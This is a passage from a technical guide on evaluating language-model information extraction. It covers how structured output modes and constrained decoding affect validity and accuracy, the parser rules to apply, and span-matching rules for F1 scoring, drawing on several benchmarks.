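This rescaling can make a weak preference look like a confident answer. The sentence about Ana Ruiz does not give her job title. Suppose the schema requires a job title from three allowed values, and the model's probabilities are 0.90 for null, 0.06 for coach, 0.03 for manager and 0.01 for player. If the schema doesn't permit null, the decoder blocks it and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.10. Coach rises to 0.60, and the schema has caused a hallucination.

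Blocking one token at a time can also make the model output a label it would otherwise rarely choose. Suppose the label set contains "organization" and "football stadium", and the model's probabilities for Rapid Wien are 0.60 for "football club", 0.35 for "organization" and 0.05 for "football stadium". If each word is one token, "football" is a legal first token with a probability of 0.65. The decoder then blocks "club" and leaves only "stadium", so the model answers "football stadium" 65% of the time. If the decoder had compared complete legal labels, the probability of "organization" would have been 0.35/0.40, or about 88%. Putting the label set in the prompt as well reduces this risk, because the model is then less likely to start a label outside the set.

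### What the mode guarantees

The guarantee covers only the form of the answer, so an output that labels "Rapid Wien" as a location instead of an organization still fits the schema. Google's *Structured outputs* documentation for its Gemini models advises developers to validate the values. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* page says that a model may hallucinate values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values in that case.

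Even the form has exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page lists three for its Claude models:

- A refusal for safety reasons overrides the schema. The request still returns a success code, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it.
- An answer that reaches the token limit stops wherever it happens to be, often in the middle of a record.
- Labels may come back with different capitalization, such as "Football Club" for "Football club". The evaluator should compare labels without regard to case.

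OpenAI also offers an older option, JSON mode, which guarantees only that the answer is valid JSON. The answer may have the wrong fields, so it still needs a check against the schema.

Turning on structured output mode changes the prompt as well as the decoding. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the format, and Databricks' *Structured outputs* page describes similar additions on the company's data platform. Running the same prompt with and without the mode therefore also compares two slightly different prompts.

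Providers also order the fields differently, which matters for a reasoning field like the one in Lin's experiment. OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema. Claude writes all required fields first, so an optional reasoning field at the top of the schema comes after a required label. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Anyone who adds a reasoning field should make it required and test it on a few documents first.

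### Schema features and limits

The three main providers support different parts of JSON Schema. The table gives OpenAI's rules as of August 2026, Google's as of October and Anthropic's as of 1 December.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | limit on the size of the compiled grammar, with no number given | no numbers; may reject very large or deeply nested schemas |
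| Fields the model may leave out | none | up to 24 | allowed |
| Fields with alternative types, such as text or null | allowed | up to 16 | allowed |
| Schemas that contain themselves | allowed | not allowed | allowed |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | enforced | not supported | supported |
| Length of lists | minimum and maximum | only "at least one item" | minimum and maximum |

The limits on fields that can be null affect extraction most. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so schemas usually let each field be either text or null. OpenAI accepts a schema with 20 such fields, but Anthropic's limit is 16. To compare both companies' models with one schema, the evaluator can make every field plain text, define a value such as "not stated" for missing information, and have the scoring program treat that value as null.

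Software libraries can hide such differences by changing the schema before sending it. Anthropic's Python library removes unsupported rules, such as a minimum value, from the schema and writes them into the field's description. If a field is supposed to hold keys that the schema doesn't list, the library sends a schema that lets Claude return only an empty object there. The evaluator should therefore save the schema that the library sent.

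Schema support depends on the platform as well as the model. Databricks allows at most 64 keys in a schema, whichever company made the model, and does not enforce list lengths.

### How often answers are invalid

Invalid answers are rare when the format is simple. Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4 without demonstrations and found no invalid answers among 2,000 on CoNLL-2003, five among 1,050 on nested entities and three among 284 on event triggers. But when GPT-4 had to return triggers and arguments together, 34 of 284 answers (12%) were invalid. The researchers suggest that the complicated format description and the difficulty of the task caused this.

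Some answers parsed but contained errors that a program could detect. On CoNLL-2003, 44 of GPT-4's 1,948 errors were types outside the label set. On relation triplets, 24 of 554 errors were spans that did not occur in the text.

According to *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from documents, format errors are the main problem for models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Some return a copy of the schema instead of filling it in. A copied schema can be valid JSON, so a parser that doesn't check the fields may accept it. Slightly larger models sometimes return the right structure with most fields empty, which even a full format check will accept.

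Large forms cause trouble for strong models too. For *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and colleagues gave 35 PDFs to six then-leading models: GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt contained the schema and asked only for JSON that conformed to it. Only 107 of the 210 answers (51%) were valid.

| Documents | Fields in schema | Average length of the reference record, in tokens | Valid answers |
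|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 883 | 40 of 60 |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 |
| Companies' financial reports | 369 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 |

Answer length explains much of this pattern. Research papers need few fields, but one of them is the reference list, which can run to over 100 items. Credit agreements average 137 pages but need very short answers. All 40 GPT and Gemini answers on the agreements were valid, and the 20 failures came from Claude's limit of 100 pages per PDF rather than the output format.

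The other 83 failures were of four kinds. Forty-one answers were empty, 36 of them from the two GPT models. Another 31, all from Claude and Gemini models, had a trailing comma, as in `{"text": "Ana Ruiz",}`, which is valid in JavaScript but not in strict JSON. Nine answers broke off before the end, and in two cases the input was too long for the model.

The result for financial reports, 0 of 42, partly reflects a strict parser. Trailing commas caused 20 of the failures, and a program can easily remove them. The repaired answers might still have broken the schema or contained wrong values, so nobody knows how many were usable, but the zero is weak evidence that the models could not fill in a form with 369 fields. The 19 empty answers on these reports are more worrying because they contain nothing to repair.

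### The rerun with structured output modes

Constrained decoding should prevent trailing commas, so Ferguson and colleagues repeated all 210 attempts with the providers' structured output modes. The share of valid answers fell to 37% (77 of 210). All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which eliminated 26 previously valid answers. The Claude models produced valid answers only for sports results, which eliminated another seven, all on research papers. On the remaining combinations, the GPT and Gemini models went from 64 valid answers to 67. The drop therefore came almost entirely from providers refusing some schemas.

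Some models improved greatly when the schema reached them. The table shows the percentage of fields each model got right, counting every field of a failed answer as wrong.

| Model | Credit agreements: prompt only | Credit agreements: structured mode | Research papers: prompt only | Research papers: structured mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 6.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
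| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 83.8 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6 | 88.5 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |

In structured mode, GPT-5.2 rose from 6% to 51% on research papers, and GPT-5 rose from 0% to 32%. The published structured-mode average for research papers is 14.7%, down from 20.8%, but the six models' scores average 24.5%. The structured modes therefore did better on research papers overall, even though both Claude models scored zero. GPT-5 did worse on credit agreements in structured mode, and the drop was in accuracy, since the model had already given valid answers for all ten documents.

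All six models are now at least one version behind, and providers have since changed their schema support, but they still reject some schemas. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for generating output that follows a schema, reports tests with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude, the share of requests rejected because of the schema rose from 4.5% for the simplest schemas to 91% for the most complex.

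When the provider turned down a request, the test program sent it again in plain JSON mode. In one run of 100 requests, Claude needed this fallback 55 times, 45 times because the program had sent too many requests at once and 10 times because of real rejections. A score that counts all 55 as failures mostly measures the rate limit. A score that counts only the 10 real rejections as failures gives the rate-limited requests credit for their fallback answers, so it is an upper bound on how well the schema mode works.

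### Rules for the parser

The parser's rules can move a score by several points, and it is tempting to relax them once a favoured model fails. The evaluator should write them down and test them on development answers before running the test set. These are reasonable defaults:

| Case | What the program does | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence or a sentence around the JSON | removes it and parses the rest | valid, marked as repaired |
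| Trailing comma | removes it | valid, marked as repaired |
| Label outside the set | ignores capitalization, otherwise keeps the record | false positive |
| Quoted span not in the text | ignores differences in spacing, otherwise keeps the record | false positive |
| Empty list | accepts it | valid answer with no records |
| No text at all | nothing | failure |
| Refusal | nothing | failure, listed separately |
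| Answer cut off at the token limit | repeats the request once with a higher limit | failure if cut off again |
| Rate limit or network error | repeats the request until it goes through | not counted |
| Provider rejects the schema or document | nothing | failure, listed separately |

The parser must distinguish an empty list from an empty response. An empty list is the model's answer that the text contains nothing to extract, which may be correct. A parser that treats an empty response as an empty list will mark it correct on every text with no records.

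When a model returns a label outside the set, the evaluator can accept obvious variants, such as "ORG" for organization, if the list of variants comes from development documents and applies to every model. It is not acceptable to decide during scoring that "football club" is close enough to organization, because the prompt asked for one of four labels.

Retries after an invalid answer need a fixed limit, which can be zero but should be the same for every model. If 12% of answers are invalid and each retry is an independent attempt, one retry leaves 1.4% invalid. In practice, the gain is usually smaller because the same difficult documents tend to fail again. Retries also make results look better than they would be for a user who doesn't retry, so the report should include the share of answers that were valid on the first attempt.

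The last decision is how failures enter the score. Suppose 100 documents contain five records each, and a model returns valid answers for 88 of them, with precision and recall of 0.80 on those. F1 on the valid answers is 0.80. If the 12 failures count as answers with no records, their 60 records become false negatives:

F1 = 2 × 352 / (2 × 352 + 88 + 148) = 704/940 = 0.75

The score that counts failed answers as zero is the better headline figure, because a user would be missing the records from those answers. Leaving failures out also favours models that fail on hard documents. On *ExtractBench*, GPT-5 got 80% of fields right in its valid answers, the highest of the six models, but 10 of its 13 valid answers were for credit agreements, the easiest documents. Across all models, the share of fields right was 73% in valid answers and 4.6% when failures counted as zero. The 4.6% depends heavily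 on the financial reports, which make up 84% of the fields.

Micro-F1 still doesn't penalize an unusable answer when the text contains nothing to extract, because there are no records to miss. Evaluations should therefore report the share of invalid answers alongside F1, broken down by cause.

The evaluator should save every raw answer together with the provider's code for why the model stopped. If a parsing rule turns out to be wrong, the evaluator can apply a corrected rule to the saved answers from all models without querying them again, and report the scores under both versions.

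## Whether asking for a format lowers accuracy

A model that labels Rapid Wien correctly in plain prose might get it wrong when it also has to write brackets and field names. If formatting lowers accuracy, an F1 score on JSON records reflects both the model's extraction skill and the effect of the format. That effect may also differ between models, in which case the choice of format can change their ranking.

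The loss in accuracy could have two causes. The format instruction can affect the answer from the first token on, and a structured output mode blocks tokens that would break the schema. An evaluator can switch either on or off, even with a closed model, but early experiments often changed both at once.

### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, under four conditions: free text, free text that a second request converted into a format, an instruction to use a format such as JSON, and the provider's JSON mode. On three reasoning tasks, looser formats usually scored higher, and JSON mode usually scored lowest. On four classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as the alternatives or better, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose a diagnosis from a list of 49.

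Two of the reasoning results have simpler explanations than the format itself. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered without reasoning first. A schema that puts a required reasoning field first, like the one that raised accuracy in Lin's experiment, avoids this.

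In the other result, Claude 3 Haiku answered school-level math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. It scored 87% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, and 23% when it named them. Tam and colleagues took such drops as evidence that strict schemas hurt reasoning, but they also report that 60% of Haiku's JSON answers on this task failed to parse. Since 23 and 60 add up to nearly 87, most of the drop probably came from broken JSON rather than bad arithmetic.

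Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured generation software. Kurt's main objection was that the prompts were not comparable. For the last-letter task in JSON mode, the prompt told Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" but did not mention JSON or any fields. Kurt also questioned the scoring, in which Claude 3 Haiku picked the final answer out of each response. On one saved set of free-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Haiku and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

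Kurt then reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Accuracy was 78% with the structure enforced and 77% without it on the word problems, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. These gains are small, and the four points on last letters amount to six of 150 questions. .txt also has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the rerun is good evidence that the large losses first reported for this model came from the prompts.

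Some of the original data also supports this. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, it scored higher on all three reasoning tasks with OpenAI's newer schema enforcement than when the prompt only asked for the format. On the word problems, for example, it scored 91.7%, compared with 87.2%. Free text was still best on two of the three tasks.

### The cost of the request and the cost of enforcement

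In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by keeping the prompt fixed and turning enforcement on and off. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. For the six open models, requesting a format lowered reasoning accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement did raise the share of valid answers from 56% to 92%.

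They also compared answers question by question for each combination of open model, reasoning task and format. The format made a statistically significant difference in 39 of the 72 combinations, and in 36 of those the difference already appeared when the prompt only requested the format.

Asking for a format probably lowers accuracy because it leaves the model less room to work through the problem. In about 110,000 pairs of answers, the structured answer was shorter than the free one 71% of the time, typically by 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most. Letting the model answer freely and reformatting the answer in a second request raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, compared with producing the format in one pass. Turning on reasoning before the answer raised it by 9.2 points, though part of that gain probably has nothing to do with the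 format, since reasoning also improved several models' free answers.

The closed models did much better. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the three reasoning tasks, in percent, and the change in percentage points when the answer had to be JSON. Reasoning before the answer was turned off.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.9 | −3.3 |
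| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +1.9 | +4.3 |

Only the oldest of the four models lost accuracy. Most of GPT-5.4-nano's gain came from the logic puzzles, where the fields seem to have helped the model organize its reasoning. All four models are small and cheap, so the results may not hold for their makers' flagship models.

Enforcing formats other than JSON was much riskier. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics with enforced XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem, so a newer model does not necessarily handle every enforced format better.

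The scoring method also exaggerated how much asking for a format lowered accuracy. Lee and colleagues measured an average loss of 10.1 points on mathematics when a program found and compared the answers, but 6.6 points when a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent. The program had missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, which accounted for about a third of the 10.1-point loss.

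### Why blocking invalid tokens need not hurt

Enforcing the format lowers accuracy only slightly, which is consistent with a proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026). They show in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking tokens cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer.

Suppose the correct answer Y* consists of the tokens s₁ to s_T. Without enforcement, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

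p(Y*) = p(s₁) × p(s₂) × … × p(s_T)

At step t, enforcement divides each permitted token's probability by the sum for all permitted tokens, Z_t, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the schema permits every token of the correct answer, the new probability of the whole answer is

q(Y*) = p(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ p(Y*)

Dividing by a number no greater than 1 cannot make the result smaller. The two sides are equal only if every token the decoder blocks along the way had zero probability.

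For example, suppose each label is a single token and the model's probabilities for Rapid Wien are 0.6 for "organization", 0.1 for "location" and 0.3 for "club", which is not in the label set. Blocking "club" leaves a total of 0.7, so the probability of the correct label, "organization", rises to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, and that of "location" rises to 0.14. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so if the correct token was the most probable before the blocking, the model still picks it afterwards.

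The guarantee does not mean that accuracy will improve. In the earlier "football stadium" example, the decoder blocks nothing at the first step because "football" is a legal first token, so "organization" stays at 0.35. The model still gives a wrong label, but one from the allowed set.

The assumptions are easy to break in practice:

- **The schema must permit the correct answer.** It does not if the right value is null and the schema requires a job title.
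- **The prompt must stay the same.** Some providers add formatting instructions when the structured output mode is on.
- **The reasoning must stay the same.** If the model writes its reasoning inside the JSON, enforcement can change the reasoning too, for better or worse.
- **Invalid answers must count as wrong.** If the parser accepts JSON inside a code fence, some answers that enforcement would block are correct, and blocking them can lower the score.

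Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models. On last-letter concatenation, when Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then wrote a JSON answer, enforcing the JSON format left accuracy at 53.6%. Also requiring the answer to be exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. Similarly, an extraction schema that lists the allowed types rules out more wrong answers than one that accepts any text.

Another of their experiments shows why the schema and the prompt should use the same label names. Four models classified film reviews as Positive or Negative. Restricting the output to those two labels changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When the prompt still asked for those labels but the decoder allowed only other words, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

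Some of the study's gains from enforcing JSON are due in large part to strict scoring. On the word problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% with JSON requested and 86.7% with JSON enforced, because only 0.2% of its unenforced answers met the parsing rules. Those rules rejected JSON in a code fence, which many evaluators would accept. Reasoning inside JSON did lower accuracy, however. On the last-letters task with JSON enforced, Llama 3 8B scored 2% when it reasoned in a JSON field and 71% when it reasoned freely first. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% and 95.7%, respectively.

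### A 25-point loss from enforcement

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about which cause matters more. Verma ran three open models on 200 school mathematics problems, five times each, with free answers, with JSON requested and with JSON enforced. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
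| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

Requesting JSON helped two models and cost the third 3.4 points. Enforcement lowered accuracy for all three, by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

This result is consistent with the proof, because the experiment may not meet the proof's assumptions. The enforced grammar covered the whole response, so it could change the model's working as well as its final answer. The score for requested JSON may also include correct answers that the grammar would have blocked. Verma measured the size of the loss but did not establish what caused it. Enforcement can seriously reduce accuracy in practice, even though it is harmless under ideal conditions.

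The two studies also report opposite effects for the one model they share, Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points on competition mathematics, while Verma found that it raised accuracy by 4.2 points on easier problems. Even the direction of the effect depends on the task and the prompt, so an evaluator cannot correct for it with a published figure.

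Verma's first run had a different problem. Qwen3-8B's free answers scored only 27.2% because its reasoning mode was on and the token limit cut off most responses before the answer. Someone who hadn't checked why the score was so low could have mistakenly reported that JSON more than tripled the model's accuracy.

### How far the mathematics results carry over

Solving a mathematics problem takes several steps, so a format that shortens the model's working can lower its accuracy. Extraction mostly requires finding a stretch of text, copying it and choosing a type, so Lee and colleagues expect smaller losses on simpler extraction tasks. However, the mathematics experiments used JSON with one or two fields, whereas an extraction schema can have hundreds. For extraction, the mathematics results may therefore overstate the harm from shortened reasoning and understate the difficulty of following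 the format.

The function-calling tests in Verma's book are closer to extraction, because the model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments from a user's request. Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost 25 points on mathematics, lost none here when the decoder enforced the schema, and its calls were already valid without enforcement. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%, so most of the newly valid calls were still wrong.

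*LLMStructBench* tested extraction directly, on 995 messages such as support tickets and equipment loan requests. The table totals the results of 22 open models under five strategies. The second column counts whole messages and the next two count individual errors, so one message can add several errors.

| Strategy | Fully correct messages | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing fields or values | Failed messages |
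|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON mode, no schema | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| The same prompt, with JSON mode | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Schema enforced, not in the prompt | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Schema enforced and in the prompt | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

The second and last rows use the same prompt and differ only in enforcement. With enforcement, failures nearly disappeared and missing values fell by more than half, but wrong values rose by 46% and the number of fully correct messages fell slightly. A small family of Phi models caused many of the failures in the second row, so most other models had fewer failures for enforcement to fix. The last two rows show that the schema should be in the prompt even when the provider enforces it, since removing it reduced the number of correct messages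 by about 1,500.

The pattern also holds for GPT-4o, the one closed model in the study. Its answers contained at least one error in 473 messages with the prompt alone and in 555 with enforcement, and nearly all of those answers had a wrong value. The share of fully correct records fell from about 52% to at most 44%. Some fields hold free text, such as the description of a computer fault, and a reworded description counted as a deviation, so part of the rise in errors may be different wording rather than wrong information. Both conditions had the same scoring rule, though, so enforcement did change what GPT-4o wrote.

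Trading failures for wrong values can lower F1. In the earlier example, 88 of 100 documents had valid answers, and F1 was 0.75 when the 12 failures counted as answers with no records. Suppose enforcement makes those 12 answers valid, with five records each, and all 60 records are wrong. The missed records stay missed, and 60 false positives join them:

F1 = 2 × 352 / (2 × 352 + 148 + 148) = 704/1,000 = 0.70

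F1 rises only if at least 23 of the 60 new records are correct. That many may not be, because the documents on which a model fails to produce valid JSON are often the hard ones. A wrong record is also harder for a user to notice than a missing answer.

Other extraction tests found mostly small effects. In *Lot Machine* (2026), which covers auction catalogues, most models scored slightly higher with enforcement, but one vision model, InternVL3.5, fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Compressed models on local hardware never produced valid JSON from the prompt alone. *LitXBench* (2026) tested six closed models on extracting experiments from scientific papers, either as JSON or as program code. F1 with JSON ranged from 0.04 lower to 0.02 higher than with code, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.72 with both. Code is also a strict format, so this comparison shows that the choice between the two formats matters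 little, but it doesn't measure how much requiring a strict format lowers accuracy.

Enforcing a format can change scores greatly on record-like data. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested models on generating records such as orders and invoices. Enforcing JSON raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75%, but Hermes-4-405B, a large open model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on the first attempt. None of these extraction tests compared free answers, requested JSON and enforced JSON on a current flagship closed model.

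### A three-way test on development documents

Evaluators can measure whether, and by how much, asking for a format lowers accuracy on their own task and model. With 100 development documents, the test takes about 400 requests per model.

1. Keep the task description and label definitions identical in all three conditions. If the prompt has demonstrations, write the same examples as plain sentences for the free-answer condition.
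2. In the first condition, ask the model to list every record and its type in any form it likes. Then send that answer in a second request, with the schema, and ask for a conversion that adds nothing. Leave the source document out of the second request, so that the model cannot extract the records afresh. Read a sample of the conversions, because this step can introduce errors of its own.
3. In the second condition, put the schema in the prompt and leave the structured output mode off.
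4. In the third condition, use the same prompt with the structured output mode on.
5. Use the same reasoning level throughout and a token limit high enough that no answer is cut off. Count any that are.
6. Score the answers once with the strict parser and once with the permitted repairs. If the gap between conditions disappears after repairs, the problem was the parser.

The first and second conditions differ in whether the prompt requests a format, and the second and third differ in whether the provider enforces it, apart from any instructions the provider adds. The comparison should be document by document, since a difference of 0.02 in F1 may come from two or three documents. If the provider rejects the schema, as happened in the *ExtractBench* rerun, the second and third conditions should both use the same simpler schema.

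*Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) added a fourth condition for models that write out their reasoning. Enforcing JSON on the whole response had also constrained the reasoning, so this condition reused the reasoning from the unconstrained run and enforced the schema only on the final answer. Evaluators of closed models can approximate this by turning on the provider's reasoning setting, which lets the model reason before it starts the visible answer.

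| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| All three score about the same | the format costs little | use the enforced schema |
| Free answers score higher than both JSON conditions | the request leaves too little room for working | a required reasoning field placed first, or a higher reasoning level |
| Requested JSON beats enforced JSON | the schema blocks some correct answers or changes the reasoning | check null values, label names and field order |
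| Enforced JSON beats requested JSON | invalid answers | repair them in the parser, then compare wrong values |

Which score to report depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If records produced with the enforced schema will go straight into a database, their score is the relevant one, even if free answers would have been more accurate. If the question is how well the model understands the documents, the evaluator should report the free-answer score as well. A clear gap between the two scores also makes the two-step method a candidate for the finished system, though it requires a second request for every document.

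## Scoring the answers against the reference labels

After parsing, a scoring program compares the model's records with the reference labels and counts the matches. How it defines a match can affect the score more than most prompt changes do. On one group of extraction tasks in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, average F1 was 0.21 under a strict matching rule, 0.43 under a medium one and 0.71 under a lenient one.

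### The running example under four rules

Suppose a model returns these four records for the sentence about Ana Ruiz:

| Model's record | Reference record | Strict match | Soft match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The University of Michigan, organization | University of Michigan, organization | wrong | correct |
| Ana Ruiz, person | Ana Ruiz, person | correct | correct |
| Rapid Wien, location | Rapid Wien, organization | wrong | wrong |
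| Friday, miscellaneous | none | wrong | wrong |

Under strict match there is one true positive (Ana Ruiz), three false positives and two false negatives, so F1 is 2/(2 + 3 + 2) = 2/7, or 0.29. A soft rule that ignores the extra "The" gives two true positives, two false positives and one false negative, so F1 is 4/7, or 0.57.

Now suppose better label definitions fix the last two errors, so that the model labels Rapid Wien as an organization and leaves out Friday. Strict F1 rises to 4/6, or 0.67, and soft F1 rises to 1.0. The strict score is a third lower only because of the remaining disagreement over an article.

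A scoring rule can relax the span, the type or both. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) reports all four combinations, which give these scores for the original four records:

| Rule | Span must be | Type must be | Accepted records | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | equal | equal | Ana Ruiz | 0.29 |
| Exact | equal | anything | Ana Ruiz, Rapid Wien | 0.57 |
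| Type | overlapping | equal | the university, Ana Ruiz | 0.57 |
| Partial | overlapping | anything | all except Friday | 0.86 |

The "exact" and "type" rules give the same F1 here but allow different mistakes. Papers also use "relaxed" in opposite ways. In *CardioLM* (2026), a relaxed match needs the right type and any overlap between the spans. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), it needs the exact span and can have any type. A relaxed F1 is therefore hard to interpret unless the report defines the rule.

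The scoring program also needs a rule for repeated names if it compares text instead of positions. Suppose an article mentions Rapid Wien three times and the model lists it once. If the program removes duplicates first, the answer has an F1 of 1. If every mention counts, the answer has two false negatives and an F1 of 0.5. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* used text comparison and added a second evaluation that kept the repeats.

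### What a soft rule lets through

Han and colleagues proposed their soft rule after noticing that GPT models often returned a slightly longer or shorter span than the annotators had marked. For each predicted span, the program does the following:

1. It computes the similarity between the predicted span and every reference span in the sentence, using a standard Python function that returns a number from 0 to 1.
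2. It keeps the most similar reference span.
3. It accepts the prediction if one of the two spans contains the other and their similarity is above 0.5.

The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both strings. If a span of *a* characters sits inside one of *b* characters, the similarity is 2a/(a + b). This is above 0.5 when b < 3a, so the rule accepts the longer span if it is less than three times as long as the shorter one. The table shows the rule applied to three of the pairs that Han and colleagues list and to two invented pairs.

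| Reference | Answer | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | The University of Michigan | 0.92 | accepted |
| Australia | Western Australia | 0.69 | accepted |
| war | move toward war | 0.33 | rejected |
| University of Michigan | Michigan (invented) | 0.53 | accepted |
| not handle | handle (invented) | 0.75 | accepted |

Han and colleagues count "Western Australia" as a correct answer for "Australia", so a database of countries could contain a state that was scored as correct. Their rule also accepts "Michigan" for the university, and "handle" for "not handle" in a product review, where dropping "not" changes the meaning. Yet it rejects "move toward war", one of their own examples of a reasonable answer, because the phrase is long. The steps above also don't stop two predictions from matching the same reference span, so the program needs a separate one-to-one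 rule.

The effect on GPT-4's zero-shot scores varied a lot by task.

| Task (dataset) | Strict F1 | Soft F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (CoNLL-2003) | 0.723 | 0.743 | +0.020 |
| Nested entities (ACE 2005) | 0.247 | 0.335 | +0.088 |
| Relation triplets (CoNLL-2004) | 0.265 | 0.348 | +0.082 |
| Event triggers (ACE 2005) | 0.416 | 0.459 | +0.043 |
| Event arguments (ACE 2005) | 0.294 | 0.412 | +0.118 |
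| Opinion words about a given product feature (laptop reviews) | 0.566 | 0.731 | +0.165 |

Soft matching changed little on CoNLL-2003 because names have fairly clear boundaries. The boundaries of opinion phrases are vaguer, since reasonable people could mark either "fast" or "super fast". GPT-4 remained well behind trained systems on all these tasks even with soft matching, so span boundaries explain only part of the gap.

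A narrower rule is often enough. The program can ignore capital letters, punctuation and a leading article, then require the two spans to be identical. This rule matches "The University of Michigan" with "University of Michigan" but not "Western Australia" with "Australia". Strict F1 belongs in the report in any case, because *RedactionBench* (2026) finds that it is still the dominant measure in entity recognition, and readers need it to compare the results with published scores.

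### A scoring rule for each field

In a form, the right rule depends on the field. A loan's agreement number is either right or wrong, while "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same borrower. Ferguson and colleagues therefore wrote the scoring rule for each field into the schema of *ExtractBench*. An evaluator can pick from these:

| Rule | Typical field |
|---|---|
| Identical text | agreement numbers, codes |
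| Identical text, ignoring capitals | units, status labels |
| Similar text, at least 0.8 by edit distance | names that may contain typos |
| Same meaning, according to a language model | free text |
| Identical number | counts |
| Number within 0.1% | amounts of money |
| Identical true/false value | yes-or-no fields |
| Items paired by a language model | lists of records |

Edit distance counts the single-character changes that turn one string into another. It works well for typos but badly for dates. "18 April 2024" and "20 April 2024" differ in two of 13 characters, so their similarity is about 0.85, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept the wrong date.

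Another 2026 benchmark named *ExtractBench*, unrelated to the first, scores answers by exact match, without similarity scores or language models. It converts dates to one format and collapses spaces, then requires exact equality, even for numbers. This gives the same score every time and is easy to check, but "ABC Corp" would count as an error if the label wrote the company's name differently.

The scoring program needs a rule for empty fields, because an answer can either set a field to null or leave it out. Some structured output modes require every field to be present, so a model that misses the information has to write null. The program should count that null as an omission, just as it would an absent field. Otherwise, switching on the mode would turn omissions into wrong values even if the model extracted the same information.

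Whether an omission or a wrong value is worse depends on how the output will be used. When *LLMStructBench* ranks prompting strategies, it subtracts two points for a missing value and one for a wrong one. But when it ranks models, it gives little weight to missing fields, on the grounds that a wrong value can corrupt later processing unnoticed. Its F1 also gives partial credit for similar strings and for the right value in the wrong data type, such as the text "42" where the schema asks for a number. A single score hides these choices, so it is better to report the counts of omissions, invented values and wrong values separately.

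### Matching the items of a list

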